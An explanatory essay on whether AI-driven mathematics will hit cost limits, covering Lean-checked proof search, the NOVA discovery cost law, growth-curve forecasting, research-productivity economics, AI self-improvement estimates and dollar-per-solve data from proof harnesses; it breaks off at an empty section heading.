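# Will AI-driven mathematics hit a limit because costs grow faster than returns?

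## What would count as a boundary for AI mathematics?

AI-driven mathematics is the use of AI systems to find proofs and counterexamples, and often to write them in a form that a computer can check. It was a niche field until 2025. In 2026 these systems settled many open problems (questions with no published answer when the attempt began), and in November a mathematician working with one of them proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers made in 1859.

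Results like these use up computing, money and human attention, so people disagree about whether the run must slow down or stop. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Here, a boundary is a level of mathematical progress that stays out of reach because its cost exceeds any available budget, or because no amount of computing would be enough. Diminishing returns are a weaker condition, in which each further unit of effort yields less than the one before. They slow progress but do not by themselves stop it.

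### How a system finds and checks a proof

The core of the AI system is a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to generate new text. It processes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and companies charge by the token. Training the model takes one very large computation, and each later use, called inference, takes additional computation. A company that attempts a problem ten thousand times pays for training once and for inference ten thousand times.

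By default, a model writes one answer and stops. Engineers therefore run it inside a harness, software that gives the model tools, keeps it working and checks its output. A model run this way is called an agent. Runs last from minutes to days. Alberto (2026) recounts that in July 2026 a user told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to spend at least eight hours on the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a 50-year-old problem, and the model returned a proof after one hour. The Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, took an OpenAI model 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

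*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) compares the process to the work of a research team. The system draws on published mathematics, proposes a strategy, breaks the problem into smaller claims and tries to prove each one. Many attempts run in parallel, and some agents supervise others and abandon dead ends. A human mathematician frames the question and steers. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that 10,000 AI systems ran side by side for Navier–Stokes.

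Language models also produce a lot of wrong proofs. In October 2025 the optimisation researcher Ernest Ryu tried ChatGPT on a question open since 1983. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that the model kept giving incorrect proofs whose early steps were useful. Ryu checked each one by hand, gave the correct parts back to the model, and had a proof of a simplified version of the problem after about 12 hours of work over three days.

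Lean can take over much of that refereeing. Its creator, de Moura (2025), describes it as a programming language and proof assistant that provides machine-checkable proofs. A person or a model writes the statement and every step of the argument as code, and a small part of Lean called the kernel tests whether each step follows from basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

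A successful check shows only that the code proves the statement as written. A person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one and that the proof does not assume its conclusion. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, did this for the Riemann hypothesis. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the proof is of the hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

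### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, gives the earliest clean measurements of AI's mathematical ability. Google DeepMind's specialised provers scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024. In July 2025 general models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold, and in 2026 several models reached 42, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*. Olympiad problems have known answers, though, and it was unclear whether skill at them would carry over to research. A February 2026 challenge called First Proof was a better test. Mathematicians chose ten research-level questions unlikely to be in any training data, and the models solved over half within a week.

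On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that OpenAI then solved Navier–Stokes in September and released 706 results at once in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge had begun concentrated work on it on 6 October.

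Pagel tried to measure the change by counting the famous open problems solved each year, starting from Wikipedia's list. Pagel found about 3 a year from 2015 to 2025, none solved with AI, and 13 in 2026, all solved with AI. The count is rough, since three of the 13 were not yet on Wikipedia's list and one is a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which no proof checker can settle. Even so, a fourfold increase in one year is too large to attribute to the choice of list.

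### What goes in and what comes out

Any claim that costs will outgrow returns needs a definition of both. The relevant costs are training, inference, checking and human attention. Inference gets the most publicity, with bills ranging from about $2,000 in tokens for ten results in August to a reported $15 million for Navier–Stokes. Such figures usually leave out failed attempts. Terence Tao, a mathematician who works with these tools, told Quanta Magazine that the models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Failed attempts can also be useful. Anthropic reported that an earlier run in which Claude could not resolve the Riemann hypothesis produced a different new result.

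Computers can now check some proofs far faster than people can read them. Two independent programs accepted the whole Riemann proof, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about 3. Alpöge estimates that a version written for humans would run past 250,000 pages, and mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. By Pagel's account, just under half of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in 2026 came with Lean proofs. The rest must wait for human referees or for later translation into Lean.

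The returns are harder to define. If we count problems solved, October 2026 was extraordinary, with 706 results. If we weight problems by importance, a single proof in November may outweigh all 706. We can also ask how much better people understand mathematics afterwards, a standard the mathematician William Thurston defended in 1994 and Bessis (2026) takes up again in *The fall of the theorem economy*. By that standard, the Riemann proof has so far returned very little. Tao said, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

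That may not last, and it is not true of AI results in general. Nine outside mathematicians verified and wrote up the unit distance disproof, and Will Sawin of Princeton then sharpened it. The length of the proof seems to matter more than whether a machine found it.

Whether AI mathematics has hit a limit can depend on how we measure it. If the supply of theorems doubles every few months while the number of people able to absorb them stays flat, AI mathematics is booming in output but has already stalled in how much people absorb.

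### Curves that start out alike

Arguments about a plateau often depend on the shape of a graph. The table below shows four made-up quantities that could represent an index of mathematical output. Each starts at 100 and initially grows by 10% per step. The exponential one keeps growing in proportion to its size. The logarithmic one, 100 × (1 + ln(1 + 0.1t)) at step t, gains less at every step but never stops growing. The two S-shaped ones grow almost exponentially at first, start to slow at half their ceiling and then flatten out.

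| Step | Exponential | Logarithmic | S-shaped, ceiling 1,000 | S-shaped, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 111 | 110 | 110 | 111 |
| 2 | 122 | 118 | 122 | 122 |
| 5 | 165 | 141 | 162 | 165 |
| 10 | 272 | 169 | 252 | 270 |
| 20 | 739 | 210 | 506 | 708 |
| 40 | 5,460 | 261 | 904 | 3,648 |

After two steps all four curves lie within 4% of one another. By step 5 the logarithmic curve has fallen behind, but the lower S-curve is still within 2% of the exponential. At step 10 the higher S-curve is within 1% of the exponential. Real measurements of AI are much rougher than that, so no one could tell from the first ten rows of data whether there is a ceiling of 10,000 or no ceiling.

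No exponential lasts forever, but knowing this is of little use for forecasting because it is true of both S-curves. Their ceilings differ tenfold, and growth starts to slow at about step 20 in one and step 45 in the other.

The same difficulty shows up in real data. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits an exponential to these figures and rejects an S-curve because, when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. They argue that data alone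 cannot rule out either shape.

Later measurements count against that fit. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the supposed inflection, had a horizon of about three hours, so the ceiling should be below roughly six. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, as 12 hours. The range around that estimate is 5 to 66 hours, so a ceiling below six hours is barely compatible with it. METR now warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable, and that is the region where the curves separate. The tasks are mostly software tasks, so these measurements bear on mathematics only indirectly.

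A second model from Ge and colleagues seems more useful. It treats capability as a product of separate technologies, each following its own S-curve. They prove that such a product grows exponentially at first, slows as components level off, and flattens only after the last component has passed its inflection point. With two components, the basic language model and later training in step-by-step reasoning, they put the inflection points at November 2024 and June 2026. In this model, growth continues as long as new components keep arriving, and the past curve contains no information about whether they will.

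### Four different claims

People who expect AI mathematics to hit a limit generally mean one of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The most mathematical version concerns marginal cost, the cost of one more result. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models discovery as a loop in which a system generates candidates, a verifier filters them, and engineers retrain the model on the stored survivors. Easy discoveries turn up early and often. If the chance of hitting the rarer ones falls off in a particular regular way, the cumulative cost of D distinct discoveries grows as D to the power α, with α above 1. If α = 2, the second hundred discoveries cost three times as much as the first hundred. This is a strong claim about cost but not yet a boundary, since every further discovery still has a finite cost. It also assumes that the spread of easy and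 hard discoveries does not change, and *NOVA* acknowledges that human guidance can widen what a system can reach.

A stall in the supply of computing could stop growth even if each problem cost no more than the last. The strongest brief argument for such a stall is that progress has depended on spending that multiplies every year, which no budget can sustain indefinitely. Ge and colleagues make a version of this argument about the past, attributing the levelling-off of basic language models to the "prohibitive cost of scaling". Recent evidence points against a stall, at least in the short run. METR studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with roughly 80% of the speed-up coming from the use of AI in development and none from faster growth in computing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto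 freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR foresaw no major constraint from algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in that forecast, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report.

The only limits that more spending could never remove come from logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and explicit enough for a machine to check leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. These theorems apply equally to human mathematicians, and they do not show that any particular famous problem is unsolvable.

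People often confuse the limits set by logic with a looser belief that certain problems are beyond machines in particular. The mathematician Alain Connes said in 2000 that the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a $1 million prize each, were "totally inaccessible to computers", and AI has since solved two of them. Igor Pak of UCLA doubts that AI can make any progress on whether sums such as π + e can be written as fractions, but he expects humanity to settle the question eventually. His doubt is about machines, and no theorem of logic supports it.

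The last claim is that worthwhile problems, or people able to appreciate the answers, will run short. In *mathematics and compounding*, Davies (2026) argues that expecting otherwise confuses a step change with compound growth. AI may solve the stock of problems that mathematicians now find interesting, but it can do that only once, and afterwards progress will slow to the rate at which humans find new things to care about. Machines could invent their own problems, but Davies thinks nobody could then tell deep structures from meaningless ones. Doug Clow, a reader of the essay, objected that machines might also learn to identify which new results have real-world value.

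Davies's view had some support as of August 2026, when Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's new model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and is joining OpenAI, is unimpressed by such arguments. He said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that people once claimed language models would never do mathematics, and then that they would manage contests but never research. This is a decent reply to the worry about problems, but a much weaker one to the worry about readers, who would still have 250,000 pages to get through.

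## How fast must costs rise before discovery slows?

Rising costs slow discovery only when they grow faster than the computing and money available for it. The NOVA model, by Avestimehr and colleagues, gives a formula for the cost of a discovery, which can be used to calculate how quickly computing must grow to keep discoveries coming. Economists have a parallel theory about research in general that, unlike NOVA, also covers AI that makes AI research more productive.

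### Why repeats make discoveries expensive

NOVA repeatedly generates candidates, checks them and retrains. It draws the candidates at random rather than aiming at a particular theorem, and some valid results are much more likely to come up than others.

Avestimehr and colleagues rank the valid results from most to least likely. Their main assumption is that the chance of drawing the result at rank j is proportional to 1/j^α, with α above 1. Statisticians call this a Zipf distribution, and word frequencies in a long book roughly follow one. If α = 2, the result at rank 10 is 100 times less likely than the result at rank 1, and the result at rank 100 is 10,000 times less likely.

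After S accepted draws, the result at rank j has come up about S/j^α times, up to a constant factor. This is above 1 for ranks up to about S^(1/α), so the system has probably found all of those results, the likeliest ones many times. It has also found some less likely results at higher ranks, and their total is of the same order. The number of distinct discoveries D therefore grows like S^(1/α), which means that D discoveries take on the order of D^α draws.

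With α = 2, 10,000 draws turn up about 140 different results and a million draws turn up about 1,400, so a hundred times the computing yields ten times the discoveries. Nearly all of the million draws are repeats. The marginal cost of a discovery, measured in draws, grows like D^(α−1), where D is the number of different results found so far. At α = 2 the thousandth discovery takes ten times as many draws as the hundredth, while at α = 1.2 it takes only 1.6 times as many.

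### When the computing runs short

If one candidate takes c units of computing, then D discoveries take about c × D^α in total, and a lab can keep to a target for discoveries only if its cumulative computing grows as fast as that total. If cumulative computing doubles every τ months, discoveries can double every α × τ months. Whenever α is above 1, discoveries grow more slowly than computing, but still exponentially, however large α is.

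Keeping the number of discoveries per year steady takes much less. Cumulative computing has to grow only as time to the power α. For α = 2, the computing used per year rises by the same amount each year. The number of discoveries per year would fall only if computing grew more slowly than that.

The second condition concerns M, the most that anyone will pay for one more discovery. M buys M/c candidates. Progress stops when the marginal cost reaches M, which happens near D = (M/c)^(1/(α−1)). The table gives this stopping point for a lab whose computing doubles every six months. Its last two columns cover the cases where M buys 1,000 candidates and 2,000 candidates.

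| α | Discoveries double every | Stop with 1,000 candidates | Stop with 2,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1.5 | 9 months | 1 million | 4 million |
| 1.2 | 7.2 months | 10^15 | 3 × 10^16 |

A stop at 1,000 discoveries would be a practical limit, but a stop at 10^15 would not, since a system making a million discoveries a day would take 2.7 million years to get there. A small increase in α, from 1.2 to 1.3, lowers the stopping point from 10^15 discoveries to 10^10.

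The theory depends on the value of α, which would have to come from data. Avestimehr and colleagues assign an α of about 2.0 to elementary mathematics, 1.5 to competition problems, 1.2 to research mathematics and 1.05 to open problems. They call these values "heuristic placeholders", so it would be a mistake to quote the stopping points above as forecasts.

Open problems get the lowest α, which means the mildest slowdown. α measures how lopsided the distribution is, so a field where every result is about equally hard to reach has a low α even if all of them are very hard. Avestimehr and colleagues note that for open problems the constant factors may matter more than the exponent.

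### How well the assumptions fit mathematics

Random drawing seems to be the NOVA assumption that fits mathematics worst. The cost law comes from repeated draws, and mathematicians can avoid most repeats by giving the system a list of unsolved problems. But costs can still rise without repeats. Suppose a lab works down such a list, and each attempt at the problem ranked j has a 1/j chance of solving it. That problem takes j attempts on average, so the first D problems take about D²/2. This total grows with the square of D, as in NOVA with α = 2, and a budget of 1,000 attempts per problem again runs out at the thousandth problem.

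Avestimehr and colleagues prove the law in two settings. In one, the sequence of generators does not depend on what they discover. In the other, retraining keeps pulling the system back towards a fixed base distribution, for instance by replaying the original training data. Neither setting covers replacing the model with a better one, which AI companies do every few months and which can make rare results common. The sudden jump that Pagel counted in famous problems solved with AI is hard to explain by more draws from the same distribution, because a fixed distribution would yield the easiest discoveries first.

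The law also holds only if some minimum share of the output is valid, counting repeats of known results. A system that restates textbook theorems can easily meet this condition. The condition is much less likely to hold for a system that works only on open problems, where Tao described far more failures than successes. If the valid share shrinks as the problems get harder, costs rise faster than D^α.

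The cost per candidate, c, may not stay constant either. Avestimehr and colleagues put it at roughly two arithmetic operations per model parameter for each output token, so an attempt ten times as long costs ten times as much. The runs that produced this year's proofs have differed in length by far more than a factor of ten. Measured cost curves for single problems are a better guide than the formula.

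D counts every result as one discovery, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has the same weight as a proof of a minor lemma. The law predicts how many results a given amount of computing should yield on average, but not when any particular result will arrive.

### Barriers that the loop can run into

The loop can get stuck even with plenty of computing, most simply because the system cannot generate the result at all. If retraining never expands the range of results a system can produce, its discoveries will stay within that range. Avestimehr and colleagues call this an exploration barrier. A language model can in principle produce any string of symbols, so its barrier consists of results too improbable to find with the available computing. More computing pushes this barrier back, but the amount needed may be hopelessly large.

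Human guidance can delay the slowdown much more cheaply. The model calculates the benefit of human help by multiplying three factors, one each for steering the search, improving the checking and contributing candidates. If a mathematician's hint raises the chance of a new valid result from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, discovery speeds up a hundredfold with no extra computing. Alpöge's steering of Claude towards the Riemann hypothesis may be an example, though no one has measured how much the steering helped.

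Lock-in comes from the retraining step. If each round raises the odds of an already accepted result by 10% relative to one not yet found, then after 100 rounds the undiscovered result's relative odds have fallen by a factor of almost 14,000. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that its chances then shrink so fast that the system may never find it, even in unlimited time. Anchoring the system to a fixed base distribution prevents this by keeping the distortion within a fixed factor, however many rounds pass. Anchoring cannot help with results that the base distribution doesn't contain.

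The contamination trap comes from a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose 90% of the output is invalid and the verifier accepts one in 1,000 invalid candidates. While 1% of the output is new and valid, about 8% of the newly accepted results are wrong. Once the easy discoveries have gone and only 0.01% of the output is new and valid, 90% of the newly accepted results are wrong, even though the verifier is as accurate as before. Retraining on these results can then make things worse by teaching the system to repeat the errors.

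A Lean check removes this trap. Lean accepts no false proof of the formal statement, so the error rate in the calculation is zero. The other two traps, the exploration barrier and lock-in, remain because Lean does not affect what the system generates. All three remain wherever people do the checking, as they must for the OpenAI results that came without Lean proofs.

Checking candidates also uses up budget. If checking a candidate costs nine times as much as generating it, the same money covers a tenth as many candidates as it would if checking were free. For results without a formal proof, referees' time may be a tighter limit than computing.

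### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known attempt by economists to measure rising research costs is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It treats long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, meaning the growth that each researcher produces. If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, productivity must be falling.

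Computer chips are the clearest case of falling research productivity. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by the same factor. They report similar declines in productivity across industries, products and firms. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews complementary evidence and agrees, with a small hedge. Nintil cites a follow-up in which Böing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States.

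The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for roughly half a century despite severe diminishing returns. Each doubling cost more than the one before, but the industry increased its spending to match. AI mathematics could also keep advancing for as long as someone is willing to pay the rising costs.

Some researchers dispute the finding itself. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending increased, and the response of patenting to extra research was flat or rising. But firms' growth, after allowing for their patents, declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas "might just be harder to sell."

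Patents are a crude measure of ideas because a small tweak and a major invention can each count as one patent, so a rising count could hide a fall in quality. But Fort and colleagues also found a fairly steady link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth, which makes it less likely that firms are just filing more trivial patents. Their result suggests that in AI mathematics too, the number of results per dollar could rise while their total benefit grows more slowly, and a cost curve for theorems would not show this.

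The short essay *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”, in a nutshell* argues that although each idea takes more effort to find than the last, people have also become better at finding them. Over the long run, this improvement has generally outweighed the rising difficulty, and growth has accelerated. The essay treats the slowdown of the past 50 years as an exception. The long-run acceleration came mostly from growing populations and better tools, so how far the pattern applies to AI depends on whether AI can improve its own tools quickly enough.

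### When AI improves AI

The usual model of this feedback describes the efficiency of AI software, A, meaning how much useful work a given set of chips can do. Its growth rate is proportional to R^λ × A^(−β), where R is research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for teams working at the same time, who often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones are used up. Every 1% gain in efficiency lowers the growth rate by β%.

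If people do all the research and their number is fixed, growth slows. If AI does the research on a fixed set of chips, better software means more AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

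The ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. At r = 1.26, doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by 2.4, so the same chips can run 2.4 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes only twice as much research, so it comes sooner. At r = 0.83, efficiency is multiplied by only 1.8, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

Several groups have estimated r from past software progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) is more cautious. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a new estimate and collects the older ones, including those by Davidson and Houlden (2025) and Erdil, Besiroglu and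 Ho (2024).

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Software efficiency and lab staffing | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |

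Four of the six ranges straddle 1, and the other two start at or just above it. Taken at face value, the table leans towards acceleration.

But these estimates mostly treat research as labour alone, and AI research also needs computing for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, if computing accounts for about two-thirds of research output, fixing the amount of computing cuts the returns to roughly a third of their original value. Their estimate of 1.89 would fall to about 0.6, and every other central estimate in the table would also fall below 1. Whether this correction is right depends on whether extra researchers can make up for missing experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this with data on AI companies and got opposite answers from two versions of the calculation.

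Tadepalli's model also requires fast progress both in efficiency and in the share of tasks AI can do. Without more automation, tasks that only people can do eventually limit overall progress, and without efficiency gains, a fixed set of chips has to cover a growing number of tasks. Tadepalli puts the return on automation at 3.45, well above 1, so efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the data are noisy and the model leaves out computing for experiments. The estimates of efficiency progress behind the 49% figure range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

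The AI-driven speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic doesn't settle the matter either. It is consistent with r above or below 1, because handing research to AI gives a one-time boost even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself. In a July note on a paper written with other economists, two researchers at METR (2026) list reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and of computing for experiments. They find none of these overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration, but they call their calibration "very loose". Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the effects may take decades to appear close to the threshold.

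Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that each cycle of even a strong loop takes time, because someone or something has to design, train and test the next system. Many of the equations in this field have solutions that reach infinity on a definite date, but Ord shows that this can happen only if the time per cycle shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each cycle takes at least a month, say, growth can still be faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite by a fixed date. Ord thinks growth would probably speed up until research moves at machine pace, continue for a while as a steeper exponential and then level off at some ceiling.

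Ord also warns that unlimited computing might not help in areas without an automatic way to score answers, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the result. Mathematics is unusually well placed because Lean can check a proof without human help, but there is no comparable check for whether a theorem was worth proving.

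## What does extra computing buy on a single problem?

The simplest way to use more computing on a problem is to attempt it repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, that is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. If each attempt costs c and work stops at the first success, the average total cost is c/p, which is $300 for $3 attempts with a 1% chance of success.

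Under these assumptions, the 300th attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But nobody knows p for an open problem, and each failure makes a small p more likely. A hundred failures in a row all but rule out p = 10%. They are expected if p = 0.01%, when success takes 10,000 attempts on average, and also if p = 0, when no number of attempts is enough.

### Why the curve flattens

In a made-up set of 100 problems, an attempt succeeds half the time on 50 of them, one time in 100 on another 30, and one time in 10,000 on the last 20.

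| Attempts per problem | Problems solved, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 10 | 53 |
| 100 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 93 |

Each tenfold increase in computing solves fewer new problems than the one before, although no problem has become harder. An easy problem takes two attempts on average and a hard one takes 10,000, so nearly all the money soon goes to the hard ones.

Real models show the same pattern. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, for small language models given up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On a set of mathematics problems, Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. The logarithm of pass@k roughly followed a power law in k, although the fit was poor on problems in Lean. These models are long obsolete, but two of the findings still matter.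 First, every model in the Pythia family failed to solve any of a set of programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Second, extra attempts were useful only where a program could pick out the right answer. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of mathematics problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When majority vote or a scoring model chose the answer, the share answered correctly rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. For formal proofs, Lean solves this selection problem by checking each attempt.

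The power law was a puzzle at first, because the chance of failing any one problem on all k attempts falls exponentially with k, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed the exponential fall on individual problems and showed that the power law comes from averaging over problems with different success chances. They proved that if the density of problems with success chance p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, the unsolved share shrinks like k^(−b). Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average implies this distribution of nearly impossible problems.

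The exponent b therefore determines how many more attempts are needed to make further progress. At b = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts, and at b = 0.25 it takes 16 times as many. After k attempts at each problem, one more round solves a fraction b/k of the problems still open, so the next solve takes about k/b attempts. At b = 0.5 and k = 1,000, that is 2,000 attempts. This number grows in proportion to k, without limit. NOVA's cost law has a similar shape, but its costs rise because of repeated discoveries.

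Schaeffer and colleagues also found that they could estimate b from the spread of single-attempt success rates, with 100 to 10,000 times less computing than fitting the curve directly. That would let a lab forecast how much a bigger budget would help. The forecast must assume that problems too hard to have been solved even once follow the same pattern as the rest, but some of them may have p = 0.

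### Solves against budget

Modern agents keep working on the same proof instead of making independent attempts. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measured what this achieves, using a deliberately simple harness of the same name. The model starts with a Lean file that contains a theorem and a gap where the proof should be. It edits the file in small steps, and after each edit Lean returns the errors and the goals still to prove. When the model submits the file or runs out of turns, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. If the check fails, a second model call condenses the session into notes, and the first model continues from the current file with those notes. The loop ends when a proof passes or the money runs out.

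Their accounting is stricter than most. A problem counts as solved only if the proof is found within a dollar cap, and the average cost is taken over all problems, including unsolved ones. Earlier papers often reported only the number of attempts, which can obscure the cost because one attempt may be a single model call or a series of 16 revisions. The dollar figures are token counts multiplied by list prices, so they are estimates of what was actually paid. Most configurations were also run only once, so differences of a few problems could be luck.

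PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition, gives the cleanest curve of solves against spending. The table's last column is the added spending per added solve, except in each model's first row, where it is the average cost of all solves so far.

| Model in h1 | Problems solved | Mean cost per problem | Cost of each extra solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 467 | $0.40 | $0.58 |
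| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 508 | $0.46 | $1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 554 | $0.69 | $3.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 | $1.08 | $6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 588 | $5.28 | $6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 642 | $6.63 | $17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 670 | $9.17 | $61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 672 | $17.86 | $2,920 |

The last two solves cost almost as much as the other 670 together. However, PutnamBench's maintainers had corrected the formal statement of one of the two problems after the original failure. Seven of eight new attempts on it then succeeded, so the original failure may have had little to do with difficulty. On the other problem, one of eight attempts succeeded.

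FormalConjectures100-Solved is closer to research, with a random sample of 100 research conjectures, written in Lean, that mathematicians have already settled. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, solved 50 of them with a cap below about $0.30 per problem and 64 with a cap of $4.89, so 16 times the money bought 14 more solves. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66 with a $25 cap and 73 with a $150 cap. Including money spent on failed problems, the first 66 solves cost at most $38 each on average. The higher cap allowed up to $125 more on each of the 34 remaining problems, or up to about $600 for each of the seven new solves. The DeepSeek runs may understate what the model can solve at a given cost, because a configuration error had switched off their note-taking step. On PutnamBench, that step cut the cost of reaching 554 solves from $1.96 a problem to $0.69.

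A newer model shifts the whole curve. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 66 solves with a cap below $9 and went on to 78. Eleven h1 attempts with Claude Opus 4.7 failed to prove BurnsidePrimeDegree, a theorem in group theory, at a combined cost of $6,000 and 255 hours of work. GPT-5.6 Sol then proved it in a set of runs whose successes cost $26 on average. Extrapolating from the eleven failures would have greatly overestimated the cost of a proof.

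### One long attempt or several short ones

A fixed budget can pay for one long attempt (depth) or several shorter ones (breadth). Which is better depends on how the attempts fail. Moalla and colleagues give a made-up example in which an attempt solves the problem for $1 with probability 0.8, solves it for $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails at a cost of $100. A single attempt succeeds 90% of the time and costs $20.80 on average, including failures. Two parallel attempts that both stop at the first proof succeed 99% of the time and together cost $9.92 on average. Breadth is better here because when one attempt would be expensive, the other usually finds a proof for $1 and both can stop. If attempts instead build up useful lemmas as they go, stopping one and starting afresh loses that work.

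Moalla and colleagues tested h1 on six problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The problems had been open until AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, solved them. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes that system. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 16 times on each problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that AlphaProof Nexus uses. On five of the six, a single long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at a mean cost of $138, including failures. Doing at least as well with groups of three attempts cost $202.

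The advantage for depth holds only at moderate budgets. With more money, repeated attempts reach success rates that a single attempt doesn't. On Erdős problem 152, groups of six attempts reached 94.2% for $535. On the sixth problem, number 125, all 16 h1 runs ended with Lean timing out, while the full AlphaProof Nexus solved it in half its attempts. With that problem included, one h1 attempt succeeds 68.75% of the time, slightly behind the full AlphaProof Nexus at 71.67%. The sample is also tiny, and a similar system had already solved all of its problems, so p is known to be well above zero for them. A lab doesn't know that about a new open problem.

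### What the money pays for

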